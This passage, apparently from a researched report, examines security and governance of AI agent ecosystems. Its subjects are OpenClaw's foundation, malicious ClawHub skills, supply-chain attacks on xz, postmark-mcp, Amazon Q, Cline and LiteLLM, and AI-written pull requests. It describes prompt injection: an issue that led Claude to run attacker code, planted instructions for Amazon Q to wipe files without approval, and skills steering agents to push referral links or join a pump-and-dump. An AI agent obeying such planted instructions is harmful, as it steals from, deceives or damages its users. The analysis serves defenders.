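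Palo Alto Networks sells security products, and its article describes possible attacks without testing them. The article dates from January 2026, before much of the work Steinberger describes. It exaggerates in claiming that the agent has no approval gates, since OpenClaw offers approvals and sandboxing as options. According to the overview in OpenClaw's *Security*, most chat channels now answer an unknown sender with a pairing code instead of passing the message to the agent. This stops many strangers from giving the agent orders directly, but the agent can still read hostile instructions in a web page or email that its owner asks about.

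OpenClaw accepts much of the technical criticism. Its security guidance says that "prompt injection is not solved" and that system prompt instructions are only soft guidance. It recommends limiting who can contact the agent and what the agent can reach, on the assumption that someone will manipulate the model. The dispute is mainly about who should bear the remaining risk.

Under OpenClaw's model, the operator bears the risk of installing a plugin. OpenClaw advises operators to install plugins only from sources they trust and to inspect the unpacked code first. This is reasonable advice for programmers, but many people can't read the code and must rely on the publisher's name, download counts and automated warnings, some of which an attacker can fake. Steinberger's argument justifies how the maintainers sort reports, but it doesn't show that ordinary users can tell how risky a plugin is.

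His plan to shrink OpenClaw's core has a similar limit. Moving functions into plugins reduces the code that every user must run, which helps people who install only a few plugins, but each plugin they add still has the same privileges as the framework.

### The OpenClaw Foundation's powers

The OpenClaw Foundation, which announced its launch in July 2026, gives the project an organisation that can employ people and receive donations. Steinberger had described the plan in February, when he also announced, in *OpenClaw, OpenAI and the future*, that he was joining OpenAI. The foundation has 501(c)(3) status, the American tax category for charities and similar non-profits. Its announcement names an initial full-time team of ten, six in engineering and four in operations.

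The University of Michigan is the foundation's largest donor. Other donors include OpenAI, Offline Holdings and Lobster Computer Company. Red Hat became a sponsor in September (Watt, 2026, *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation*). The foundation convenes councils on agent identity, agent profiles, evaluations and business use, where companies can work on shared standards.

Steinberger remains in charge. According to the announcement, "Peter keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones". This matches the notes to This Week in Startups' *How the OpenClaw foundation bullet-proofed its future* (2026), an interview with Dave Morin about the foundation's origins. OpenAI therefore both donates to the foundation and employs the person who makes its main technical decisions. OpenAI has committed to keeping OpenClaw open and independent, and the licence would let others continue the project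 separately if OpenAI broke that promise.

The foundation has changed who pays for the work more than who directs it. Paid staff still matter for security, because volunteers have limited hours. Steinberger once handled releases alone but now works on them with a foundation employee, who may catch a mistake or a suspicious change. Tencent has also assigned full-time maintainers to security and ClawHub.

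The project's power over other people depends on which of its services they use. Maintainers can reject a contributor's code, revoke a role or ban an account. ClawHub can remove a publisher's listings, but not copies of the same files on GitHub. The project has almost no power over a fork. If the foundation owns the trademark, it could object to a misleading use of the name, but the fork's developers could continue under another name.

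The announcement describes the foundation's work as governance, funding and paying people, and sets out no procedure for disciplining anyone. It promises users "Your agent, your machine, your rules", which leaves little room for a central authority over how they use their agents. That freedom appeals to honest operators who want to control their own data, but it also means the foundation cannot stop someone from using a private copy to harm others.

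### How the Agentic AI Foundation differs

The Agentic AI Foundation spreads authority across more organisations. The Linux Foundation (2025) announced it in December 2025 as a home for three projects: Anthropic's MCP; goose, the payments company Block's open-source agent framework; and AGENTS.md, OpenAI's format for giving coding agents instructions about a project. The new foundation had more than 200 members by July 2026, according to OPAQUE (2026), a security company that had just joined.

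Paying members of the Agentic AI Foundation have formal power. The foundation says its top membership tier costs $350,000 and has eight places, each with a seat on the governing board. These members vote on policy and influence the budget and the approval of new projects. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the first eight. A technical committee and the projects' maintainers also help decide which projects join.

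This structure makes the foundation less dependent on one person than OpenClaw is, but gives large companies more influence. It does not give the foundation more control over strangers who publish extensions or modify code. MCP has one of the industry's most formal governing structures, yet the rules of its official registry provide for less moderation than the rules a much smaller organisation sets for ClawHub.

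Shared standards could eventually influence some people outside the projects. OPAQUE plans to contribute specifications for agent identity and for verifiable records of what an agent did, and the OpenClaw Foundation has its own council on identity. If many agent products refused extensions from publishers who could not meet such a standard, even publishers who belong to neither foundation would have a reason to comply. Operators could still remove the check by modifying their own copy of the software.

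## Cases of malicious skills on ClawHub

According to The Hacker News (2026), the only restriction on publishing a skill on ClawHub in January 2026 was that the publisher's GitHub account had to be at least one week old. OpenClaw was two months old, and its users were connecting agents to their email, messages and files. Late that month, a security researcher showed how an attacker could use ClawHub to run code on strangers' machines, just as criminals were starting to do so.

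### Faked popularity

Researcher Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm Dvuln, published a skill called "What Would Elon Do", which promised to help people make decisions like Elon Musk. 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* reports that anyone who used it saw a message saying they had just been hacked, harmlessly.

ClawHub displayed each skill's download count but did not check for repeat downloads by the same person. O'Reilly requested his own skill in a loop until the count passed 4,000. The skill rose to the top of the download chart, and developers in seven countries downloaded it before he stopped the experiment, according to the technology news site The Stack. O'Reilly avoided the initial distrust that Friedman and Resnick say newcomers face, because he could inflate the download count that users treated as a measure of reputation.

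By March, ClawHub was limiting how fast one user could download skills and ignoring repeat downloads within the same hour. The security company Silverfort found a way around both checks. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* explains that ClawHub's developers had left an internal function open to the public, and anyone who called it could raise a skill's download count without limit. The researchers published a skill for managing Outlook email and calendars, then sent more than 20,000 false downloads, and it became the top skill in its category.

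The skill also sent the user's name and the computer's network name to Silverfort. Over six days, the company recorded about 3,900 executions in more than 50 cities, including some executions at public companies. One person may account for many of these executions. The researchers also asked their own OpenClaw agent to choose an email and calendar skill. It picked theirs and cited the high score, which depended partly on downloads, so leaving the choice to an agent did not protect against the trick. Silverfort reported the flaw on 16 March, and OpenClaw's team fixed it in under 24 hours.

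Neither test included a similar skill with an accurate count, so they can't show how many installations the false popularity caused. They do show that an unknown publisher could get a skill to the top of the rankings with a few minutes' work, and that people then ran the code.

### How ClawHavoc worked

The criminal campaign began on 27 January. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026), by Paul McCarty, describes a first wave of 28 malicious skills over three days and a much larger one between 31 January and 2 February. The security company Koi (2026) checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found that 341 were malicious. It attributed 335 of them to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

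The attackers imitated the kinds of skills people were looking for. Koi counted 111 that posed as cryptocurrency tools and 57 as YouTube utilities. Others posed as stock trackers, Google Workspace integrations or automatic updaters, and 29 used the name of ClawHub's command-line program or a similar one, such as "cllawhub". Some briefly appeared on ClawHub's front page, according to TechRadar's *Moltbot is now OpenClaw*.

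One of these skills was presented as a tool for summarising YouTube videos. Its documentation looked professional, but the "Prerequisites" section listed a helper program called openclaw-agent as required. Windows users got a link to a compressed file on GitHub and a password to open it. The password was meant to stop antivirus scanners from inspecting the contents. The file held a trojan, a harmful program disguised as a useful one, that could record what the user typed.

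Mac users got a link to a text-sharing site that had a command to paste into Terminal. The command displayed an official-looking web address, but an encoded part of it contacted the attackers' server, which supplied the password-stealing program.

The skill itself therefore contained almost nothing for a scanner to recognise. *From Automation to Infection* (2026), by VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products, reports that no antivirus engine flagged one of the fake Yahoo Finance skills, although several flagged the programs it led to. VirusTotal concluded that "the malware is the workflow." Attackers could also replace the linked program without changing the published skill, as Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, points out. ClawHub's permanent version records preserved the skill's instructions but not the programs that the links delivered.

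The reports differ on who was supposed to follow those instructions. Koi describes a person pasting the command, while Unit 42 describes the false prerequisite as an instruction to the agent. Trend Micro, another security company, reported on 23 February that the skills tricked both people and agents. Either is possible because, by default, OpenClaw runs shell commands without asking the user. An agent could therefore run an unknown command that its user would never paste into Terminal, but no one has published figures on how often that happened.

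Koi and VirusTotal identified the Mac program as Atomic Stealer, which its makers rent to other criminals for $500 to $1,000 a month. It can copy:

- passwords saved by the system and by browsers
- the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet
- Telegram sessions and chat logs
- documents, and the keys that log a user in to other computers

OpenSourceMalware analysed a different file from the same server and judged it to be a new strain of another program, NovaStealer. Both programs are designed to steal wallets and passwords, so the name makes little difference to a victim. In both cases, the researchers examined the software to determine what it could steal, but did not observe what it took from anyone.

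Six of the skills Koi found fell outside the main campaign. Three asked users to install a fake authentication tool. Two others did search Polymarket, a site for betting on future events, but one line among hundreds gave the attacker remote control of the machine whenever the user ran a search. The last was presented as a weather tool, but it read the agent's settings file and sent its contents to an outside address. A careful user who read only the installation instructions would have caught the fake authentication tool but missed the Polymarket and weather skills.

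A publisher called hightower6eu uploaded 354 of the 386 malicious skills that OpenSourceMalware listed, including 28 copies of one automatic updater, each with a different random ending to its name. Two of the smaller accounts appeared to be connected, because skills from one fetched files from the other's GitHub page. A single account was enough to flood whole categories of search results on ClawHub, whereas the attacker Douceur describes needs many identities to pass for a crowd.

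### How ClawHub's operators responded

McCarty contacted ClawHub's administrators and Steinberger several times by email and on social media. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw* (2026) reported that Steinberger eventually answered one of McCarty's posts and, by McCarty's account, said he had too much to do to address the issue. Steinberger did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

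Steinberger had already complained on X about the abuse he received "for putting out a hobby project for free", The Stack reported. O'Reilly had a better experience with him, telling 404 Media that Steinberger engaged immediately, began pushing fixes and showed no ego. The two accounts are compatible because O'Reilly had found specific flaws that a programmer could repair, whereas McCarty was reporting hundreds of uploads, with more arriving each day. Dealing with those requires people to keep watching the site.

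Koi gave ClawHub its full list of malicious skills. It published its findings on Sunday, 1 February, according to SC Media's *OpenClaw agents targeted with 341 malicious ClawHub skills*. Within days, Steinberger added the button that let users report a skill, which was hidden if enough of them did so. Each signed-in user could have up to 20 reports open at a time, according to The Hacker News. Ostrom found this kind of monitoring in lasting communities, but the button depended on users noticing something wrong, and a password stealer finishes quickly and out of sight.

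On 2 February, VirusTotal published its own analysis and offered to help check skills before publication. OpenClaw announced a partnership with VirusTotal on 7 February, according to Penligent's *OpenClaw + VirusTotal*. That was 11 days after the first known upload in the campaign. OpenClaw said VirusTotal would check every skill with its threat database and a language model, and ClawHub would approve skills judged benign, attach a warning to suspicious ones, block downloads of malicious ones, and repeat the scans daily. OpenClaw also appointed O'Reilly as its lead security adviser. It told users that scanning was "not a silver bullet" and that a clean result did not make a skill safe.

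Removal was slower and less complete. By McCarty's last update, on 3 February Australian time, ClawHub had deleted three of the publishers' accounts, including hightower6eu. Most of the skills were still in the project's public GitHub repository, where the earliest had been available for about a week. Deleting a ClawHub account therefore did not end all access to its files. Unit 42 later found that ClawHub had removed the skills from the early campaigns or marked them as malicious, but nobody has published removal times for individual skills, so their typical lifetime is unknown.

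Koi raised its count of malicious skills to 824 on 16 February, when ClawHub had more than 10,700 skills. The newly found skills included fake security scanners. Koi did not separate skills uploaded after the partnership began from older ones it had missed, so the increase is weak evidence about whether the scans were working.

### What got past the scans

Unit 42 examined ClawHub between February and May 2026 and reported in June on five malicious skills that the site had not blocked.

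Two of the malicious skills posed as assistants for TradingView, a service for following financial markets. Their publisher uploaded them on 17 May, more than three months after the first public reports on ClawHavoc. They used the same false prerequisite as ClawHavoc and the same route through a text-sharing site, but with a new server and a new data-stealing program. ClawHub's checks had passed one of the skills and returned no verdict on the other.

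A third skill, omnicogg, came from the early period and led to Atomic Stealer. Its publisher put the harmful command at the start of a text file and added 22 megabytes of meaningless characters after it, because many scanners skip very large files. The security company JFrog exposed the skill in March, yet it was still available for download in mid-May, at least six weeks later. The failure here came after detection, since outsiders had already examined the skill and published what it did, as defenders of openness expect.

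The other two skills installed no malware. One, money-radar, offered advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges to users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Its instructions required the agent to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website before answering any question, and always to give users the links in that list. These were referral links, which could earn the publisher a commission. By editing the list, the publisher could change what every agent with the skill recommended, without releasing a new version. Referral links are common and often legal, but the skill deceived users by presenting a sales list as expert advice. Users had little reason to suspect this when the recommendation came from their own agent.

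The fifth skill, letssendit, used agents to manipulate the price of a cryptocurrency token. It worked in stages:

1. Each agent sent funds to a wallet that the publisher controlled.
2. Once enough agents had joined, the publisher bought a new token at its lowest price, before giving any to the agents.
3. The token went on public sale, where outside buyers could mistake the agents' coordinated activity for real demand.
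4. The publisher sold at the higher price, leaving later buyers with the loss.

Unit 42 calls this a pump-and-dump scheme and mentions several launches, but gives no figure for the agents involved or the money lost.

An operator might want an agent to fetch web pages, recommend products and make payments. A sandbox that hides private files would not have stopped either scheme, because neither publisher needed those files. An operator could limit the damage from letssendit by requiring approval for every payment or by keeping little money in the agent's wallet. Biased advice is harder to contain, since the user makes the final purchase willingly.

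OpenClaw banned the publishers and deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them. On 1 June, ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would also help screen skills.

### Overlapping counts and unknown losses

*Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported new figures from the security company Acronis in November 2026. Much of the count is old, although the headline suggests a new wave of attacks. SecurityWeek's *Hugging Face, ClawHub Abused for Malware Distribution* had reported in May that Acronis had found close to 600 malicious skills. Two of the 13 accounts involved were responsible for about nine in ten of them, and ClawHub had deleted the larger of the two, hightower6eu, in February.

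| Who reported the count | Date in 2026 | Malicious skills | From hightower6eu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 1 February | 341 | No figure given |
| VirusTotal | 2 February | At least 314 | 314 |
| OpenSourceMalware | 3 February | 386 | 354 |
| Koi | 16 February | 824 | No figure given |
| SecurityWeek, from Acronis | May | Close to 600 | 334 |

Adding these numbers together would count the same skills several times. The numbers are also of little use for estimating how common malicious skills are across ClawHub, because such estimates depend on how researchers choose and classify the skills they check.

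Most of the companies that investigated these cases sell protection against such attacks, so they benefit when the danger looks large and new. Koi used its report to introduce a skill scanner, and Silverfort used its report to introduce a security plugin. Unit 42's report ends with a list of Palo Alto Networks products that now includes Koi's, so Unit 42 and Koi are no longer commercially independent of each other. The companies' central finding, that real attackers used ClawHub and had a complete route from a published skill to a stolen password, is still solid. Koi published the name of every skill it counted, along with digital fingerprints of the harmful files, and OpenSourceMalware traced its own list to the same server.

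Koi, VirusTotal, OpenSourceMalware and Unit 42 do not identify any individual victims or verify any losses. OpenSourceMalware attributed almost 7,000 downloads to hightower6eu, but O'Reilly had just shown that anyone could inflate that counter. Some of the real downloads may also have come from researchers or automated tools, and a download did no harm until a person or an agent followed the false prerequisite.

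At least one claim of losses looks mistaken. The cryptocurrency news site Coinlive reported that the skill "What Would Elon Do" was a trojan that stole wallet keys and had cost users money. Unless someone later reused the name for a malicious skill, it was O'Reilly's harmless demonstration.

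## Cases of attack through code, releases and dependencies

The ClawHavoc publishers needed users to install a malicious skill, but an attacker who gets into a project's own code or releases can also reach people who have never installed a third-party skill. To make a release, maintainers normally run scripts that assemble the source code into installable files (a build), then upload those files to a package site such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. Each step depends on accounts, scripts and outside packages that an attacker can try to take over.

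### Attackers who first built trust

The xz Utils back door shows that an attacker can gain the ability to publish a project's releases by following its norms. Most Linux systems include xz, a file-compression package that one tired volunteer maintained. Someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful patches in 2021. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same people, pressed the maintainer to accept more help, and by 2023 Jia Tan was making releases. Two releases in February and March 2024 contained a hidden back door that could let the attacker run commands on servers through SSH, the usual way to log in to a remote machine.

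Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, exposed the XZ Utils backdoor on 29 March 2024 after noticing that SSH logins took about half a second too long. The first release containing the backdoor had come out about five weeks earlier, and only test versions and fast-updating editions of Linux had begun shipping it. The attacker, who used the name Jia Tan, had spent more than two years building a reputation as a contributor. Reading the public source code would not have revealed the whole attack, because Jia Tan had disguised part of it as test data and put the script that activated it only in the release archive.

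The attack on users of postmark-mcp took much less patience. Postmark, a service that sends email for other companies' software, kept an MCP server on GitHub but had not published it on npm. A developer called phanpak copied the code and published it there under the same name. According to Postmark, the developer released 15 versions before adding a back door in version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September 2025. This version secretly copied every outgoing email to the developer's address.

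ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) reports that the developer first uploaded the package on 15 September, so all 15 clean versions appeared within about two days. A long list of versions is therefore weak evidence of a long record. Koi, which discovered the back door, presents the case as a warning that a tool can behave well for months before it turns malicious, but that does not fit these dates. Koi also found that the developer used his real name and had a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects, so he was not using a disposable identity.

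Npm had not checked whether the publisher had any connection to Postmark. The MCP Registry requires publishers to prove control of an account or domain, which addresses this weakness, but only for people who find their servers there. Koi published its findings later in September. The developer ignored Koi's questions and deleted the package, but the back door kept running wherever the package was already installed.

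Koi assumed that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, and from this guessed that about 300 organisations were sending the attacker 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. ThaiCERT gives 1,643 downloads in total. Nobody has published a count of stolen emails.

### Amazon Q and the outsider's pull request

In July 2025, an attacker got harmful instructions into a release of Amazon Q, a coding assistant that runs inside the editor Visual Studio Code. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* reports the attacker's claim that they had simply submitted a pull request. This implied that Amazon's reviewers had accepted the code, but Amazon Web Services (AWS) found that it had got in another way.

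AWS's build service automatically built changes that outsiders proposed. Building a change runs its code, and the build machine's memory held a token, a secret string that lets software act on behalf of an account. A pull request could therefore expose the token even if a maintainer rejected it. AWS (2025) found that the attacker had extracted the token from memory. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) adds that the token had inappropriate permissions, which let the attacker commit code directly to the repository.

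Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* uses GitHub's public event records to date the attack. On 13 July, the attacker stored instructions in the repository that told the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources, with all its tools enabled and no requests for approval. Twenty minutes later, the attacker changed the packaging script to add the instructions to the extension only in a production build, so tests ran on clean code. Version 1.84.0, which included the instructions, was released on 17 July.

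A syntax error stopped the attack through the Amazon Q extension for VS Code. AWS says the malicious code failed to execute, while the security company Wiz, in *CodeBreach*, says it ran on users' machines before failing. Neither reports any deleted files. The extension had been installed more than 964,000 times, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025), but that figure covers the extension's lifetime and doesn't show how many people received the compromised version, 1.84.0.

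Amazon removed the packaging change about 27 hours after the release and published a clean version less than five hours later. Three people reviewed the removal, which was unusual for the project, according to Zenity Labs. AWS published its bulletin on 23 July, four days after the clean version and the same day 404 Media broke the story.

AWS replaced the token and now advises projects not to build strangers' pull requests automatically. Wiz later reported a related weakness in the builds of other AWS repositories. AWS (2026) audited all its open-source repositories in response and found no sign that anyone else had exploited it.

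### How a public issue led to a Cline release

Cline is an open-source coding agent that, by its own count, people have installed more than 5 million times. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers set up an automated job in which Anthropic's Claude read each new issue on GitHub and responded to it. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and Claude could run shell commands. The security researcher Adnan Khan, who writes as adnanthekhan in *Clinejection* (2026), realised that a stranger could use this job to publish software under Cline's name. In general terms, the route was as follows:

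1. The stranger opens an issue that contains instructions for the agent.
2. The agent follows them and runs the stranger's code on a build machine.
3. The code leaves altered files in a cache, a store of reusable files that the project's automated jobs share.
4. The nightly release job loads those files. This job holds the publishing tokens, so the stranger's code can copy them.
5. The stranger uses a token to upload a release from any computer.

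Claude never had a publishing token, and the maintainers had not given its job permission to change the source code, so someone checking only that job's permissions could have concluded that the job was fairly safe. If a project gives its issue-handling agent release credentials directly, an attacker does not need the shared cache.

Khan reported the problem privately on 1 January 2026 and tried to reach the company several more times by email and on X. After 39 days without a useful reply, he published it. Cline removed the job within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens, but staff deleted the wrong npm token, according to *Post-mortem*, Cline's account of the incident (Rizwan, 2026). The management page they checked showed no active tokens because it did not list the exposed one.

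On 10 February, an anonymous person told Khan that they had working credentials. He told Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked every old token. On 17 February, someone used an npm token that Cline had missed to publish Cline 2.3.0. Khan had noticed suspicious failures in the nightly release job between 31 January and 3 February, so an attacker may have had access before he made the flaw public.

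The only change in version 2.3.0 was a script that installed OpenClaw. Rizwan calls this harmless because OpenClaw is a legitimate project, but the same script could have installed a password stealer. The release was available for about eight hours, and the editor extensions were unaffected. The only estimate of its reach comes from a security vendor's post, *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*. The post also says the security company StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the release after about 14 minutes. If so, nearly all of the eight hours passed after detection.

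Cline has removed its AI issue-handling jobs and no longer uses shared caches in jobs that handle publishing credentials. Staff must now test that an old token has stopped working instead of trusting a management page.

### LiteLLM and the compromised scanner

Developers use LiteLLM, a Python package, to call many companies' models through one interface. It often has access to the keys for all those services. Some agent frameworks and MCP servers install it automatically, so a user may have it without knowing.

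The attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a security scanner that the project ran on its own code. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company behind LiteLLM, list three mistakes that made this possible. The build did not pin Trivy to one exact version, so a compromised copy could get in. All the build steps shared one environment, and that environment contained long-lived passwords for publishing releases.

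On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that both contained code that stole cloud credentials, SSH keys and database passwords. The source code on GitHub stayed clean throughout, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* on Mozilla.ai's blog, so reviewing it would not have caught the attack.

The attack was discovered partly by luck. Trend Micro reports that a bug in the malware kept starting new processes until the machine crashed. The research company FutureSearch was the first to warn PyPI. Its report *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how someone using the owner's account closed the public GitHub issue about the attack, while hundreds of bots filled it with irrelevant comments. Douceur's problem of multiple identities usually concerns false support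 for something, but here the fake accounts helped to hide a warning.

LiteLLM says the bad versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes, including 1 hour 19 minutes before the first report. PyPI's figure is more reliable because PyPI runs the site and records each stage. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the bad versions. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute, or roughly 258,000 over the same period, so nearly half of installations in that period took the newest version without checking it. Many of these were probably automated builds that download the same package repeatedly, so there were fewer victims than downloads, although build machines often hold valuable credentials.

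The attack did not affect users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package of the program and everything it needs, because the image pinned its dependencies. The company replaced its credentials, separated the steps of its build and published a clean version on 30 March.

Datadog Security Labs says the attack was part of a campaign by a group called TeamPCP, which also compromised telnyx, a package for phone services, on 27 March. PyPI took 3 hours 42 minutes to quarantine telnyx, even though reports from trusted researchers triggered the quarantine automatically. In such a campaign, each infected developer or build machine may supply credentials for the next attack.

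### Which safeguards would have stopped each attack

Short-lived publishing credentials replace the kind of stored token that the Cline and LiteLLM attackers used. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) describes npm's version, in which a maintainer tells npm which automated job may publish a package. The job then proves its identity and receives a credential for that release alone. Maintainers must also revoke old tokens, or an attacker can still publish with them. Short-lived credentials don't protect a release job that is running hostile code, because that code can publish while the credential is valid.

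A human approval step helps with that problem. In May 2026, npm introduced staged publishing, which holds a new release in a queue until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor, such as a security key (GitHub, *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm*, 2026). In September, npm began blocking approval until a malware scan has finished, and GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) recommends that automated jobs have permission only to add releases to the queue. Because one maintainer can still approve a release alone, these controls hinder a thief but not a dishonest maintainer, unless the project also requires a second person's approval.

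A signed build record, also called provenance, identifies the source code and the automated job that produced a file. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a standard for these records. Its first build level requires the record to exist, the second requires a hosted build service to sign it, and the third requires the service to keep builds from interfering with one another. That includes preventing one build from planting files in a cache that another uses, which is how an attacker got into Cline's release job. Sigstore is a set of free tools that sign software using short-lived certificates tied to an identity and record the signatures in a public log. LiteLLM now signs its Docker images with Cosign, one of the Sigstore tools.

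Build records protect users only if their software checks them and refuses files that fail. StepSecurity found that Cline version 2.3.0 lacked the build records that legitimate releases carried, but npm distributed it anyway. Even a valid record proves only where a file came from. Amazon's release would have passed because the harmful code was in the official repository when Amazon built the release.

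| Case | Short-lived publishing credentials | Approval by a second person | Signed build records that installers check | Fewer or pinned dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xz Utils | No, the attacker was a maintainer | Only if that person compared the archive with the source | Could have exposed the altered archive, but not the disguised test data | Protected users who stayed on older versions |
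| postmark-mcp | No, the attacker owned the package | No, he could have supplied a second account | No, unless users checked for Postmark's identity | Protected users who stayed on a clean version |
| Amazon Q | No, the stolen token gave access to the source | Yes, if the rule covered every commit and the reviewer read the packaging script | No | No |
| Cline | Yes, with the old token revoked | Yes, if npm refused direct uploads | Yes | Protected users who stayed on older versions |
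| LiteLLM | Yes, against the direct upload that occurred | Yes, if PyPI refused direct uploads | Yes | Yes, if the project had pinned a clean copy of Trivy |

Users can also wait before installing new releases. PyPI recommends a "cooldown", a setting that makes an installer ignore releases newer than, say, three days. That would have protected people from the bad versions of LiteLLM, telnyx and Cline, all of which were removed or replaced within eight hours. A three-day cooldown would have failed against xz, where the back door went unnoticed for weeks, and probably against postmark-mcp.

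Waiting to install new releases also delays urgent security fixes, unless the user makes an exception for them. It works best when automated scanners examine the releases in the meantime. The LiteLLM malware was exposed because someone ran the code and it crashed their machine. If everyone waited and the scanners missed an attack, nobody would be running the code to notice such a crash.

### OpenClaw's releases and dependencies

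Steinberger once made every OpenClaw release himself, but the project has since adopted several of these safeguards. Under OpenClaw's *Release policy*, maintainers must cryptographically sign the label that marks the source code for a release, and the publishing job rejects unsigned labels. For its official npm plugins, OpenClaw tests the exact files it will publish. Maintainers never replace a published version, so a fix gets a new version number.

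In OpenClaw, permission to change the code does not include permission to approve a release. An attacker with a token like the one stolen from Amazon could therefore change the code but would still need someone to approve the release. GitHub lets projects forbid people from approving releases they started, and OpenClaw's approval step requires a second person only if that setting is on.

OpenClaw publishes its core package with short-lived credentials, according to its *Release Branches*. A copy of the release policy from April 2026 shows one exception: moving a version from the beta channel to the default one still required a stored npm token. Anyone who stole that token could have steered ordinary users to an older, vulnerable version without uploading anything new.

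The maintainers have also cut the number of outside packages in the core. Vincent Koc, the foundation's chief architect, told GitHub that recent supply-chain attacks led the team to review its dependencies closely and get to know the maintainers of those that remain. Steinberger argues in OpenClaw's own account that a poisoned package now has fewer ways to reach a user, although installing a plugin can bring its dependencies back. Knowing an upstream maintainer makes it easier to check a suspicious release, but not if the maintainer is the attacker. Projects that relied on xz might well have been reassured by Jia Tan, the co-maintainer who planted its backdoor.

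Before each release, OpenClaw checks its dependencies against lists of known problems. A package known to contain malware stops the release, while an ordinary security flaw produces only a warning and is fixed in a later version, so that routine flaws don't delay every release. This check would not have caught LiteLLM's bad versions during the 79 minutes before anyone reported them, so OpenClaw also publishes a list of exact dependency versions to help people who repackage the program avoid untested updates.

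## Maintainers' accounts of reviewing AI-written contributions

OpenClaw's release checks apply to code that its maintainers have already accepted. Deciding what to accept has become harder since agents made pull requests easy to produce. Most of what outsiders know about this work comes from maintainers' interviews and blog posts, though a few researchers have checked parts of these accounts against GitHub's records.

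### Copied pull requests and new signs of good faith

Josh Lehman, one of OpenClaw's maintainers, told GitHub that some contributors had hundreds of pull requests open. They ran what he called automated software factories, which searched the project for issues to fix. Steinberger calls the results "prompt requests". The maintainers did not want to turn these people away, and they often rewrite the code themselves when a submission contains a good idea. Vincent Koc says a good share of the first-time contributors whose changes were accepted are non-developers who needed one particular thing to work.

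Koc also describes people who copied other contributors' pull requests. OpenClaw awarded badges for the number of changes a person had merged into the project, and the maintainers treated those badges as a sign of trust. Anyone who got a copied change merged therefore gained credibility from someone else's work. Building a reputation this way takes far less work than Jia Tan's years of useful patches to xz. Koc doesn't say whether any of the copiers later submitted hostile code, and some may only have wanted the badge. Steinberger mentions a company that used an automated pull request to advertise its product.

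The maintainers now give less weight to counts and ask contributors for a transcript of their conversation with the agent, screenshots, tests and an explanation of their thinking. Steinberger doesn't mind who wrote the code, as long as the contributor "actually thought about this feature".

Maintainers can use this evidence to tell careful contributors from careless ones, but it is less useful for catching liars, because a model that can write a patch can also write a plausible transcript. A developer at Continue, a company that makes AI coding tools, built a program that adds a contributor's prompts to each saved change. In Continue's *We're Losing Open Contribution* (2026), he concedes that nothing stops contributors from lying. Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, wants AI companies to sign these records so that nobody can alter them. Even a signed record would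 cover only what the person typed to that company's model.

### How widespread the floods are

These accounts may not be typical, because OpenClaw is an unusual project and maintainers with overflowing queues have the most reason to speak up. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tested such complaints on 294 widely used GitHub projects. It used activity from 2023 and 2024 to project 2025 as if nothing had changed, then compared the projection with what happened. People opened 6.8% more pull requests than projected, about 520 extra a week across all the projects. The share that maintainers merged was only about 1% lower than projected overall, but 18% lower for people who contributed to a project just once.

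An increase of 6.8% is much smaller than the word "flood" suggests, but the data stop in December 2025, when OpenClaw was about a month old. The researchers also couldn't isolate the effect of AI, because they had no comparison group of projects without it. They expected more new issues but found 8% fewer.

*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) covers a later period. The researchers searched 10,000 popular, mature projects for pull requests that maintainers had marked as "slop", a common word for low-quality AI output. They found 1,786 in 76 projects, with two projects accounting for 42% of the total. The monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May and stayed near that level through July. Maintainers merged 11 of the pull requests and typically closed the rest within hours.

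Those figures are a minimum, since many projects may reject such work without labelling it. Some labels may also be wrong, since only 14% of the contributors disclosed AI use at the outset, and in 117 cases the maintainer's stated reason was just that the change looked AI-generated. The most prolific contributor in the dataset opened 52 of the pull requests, so the people Lehman describes, with hundreds each, are extreme even among projects with this problem.

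Maintainers suspected malicious code in only three of the 1,786. This is weak evidence that attacks are rare, because a maintainer who flags a change has already noticed something wrong with it, and a competent attacker's change would look like good work. Interviews have the same gap, since maintainers can't describe malicious code they merged without noticing. Estimating how much they missed would require re-examining a random sample of accepted changes, which neither Afroz and colleagues nor Raskin and colleagues set out to do.

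### OpenClaw's security reports

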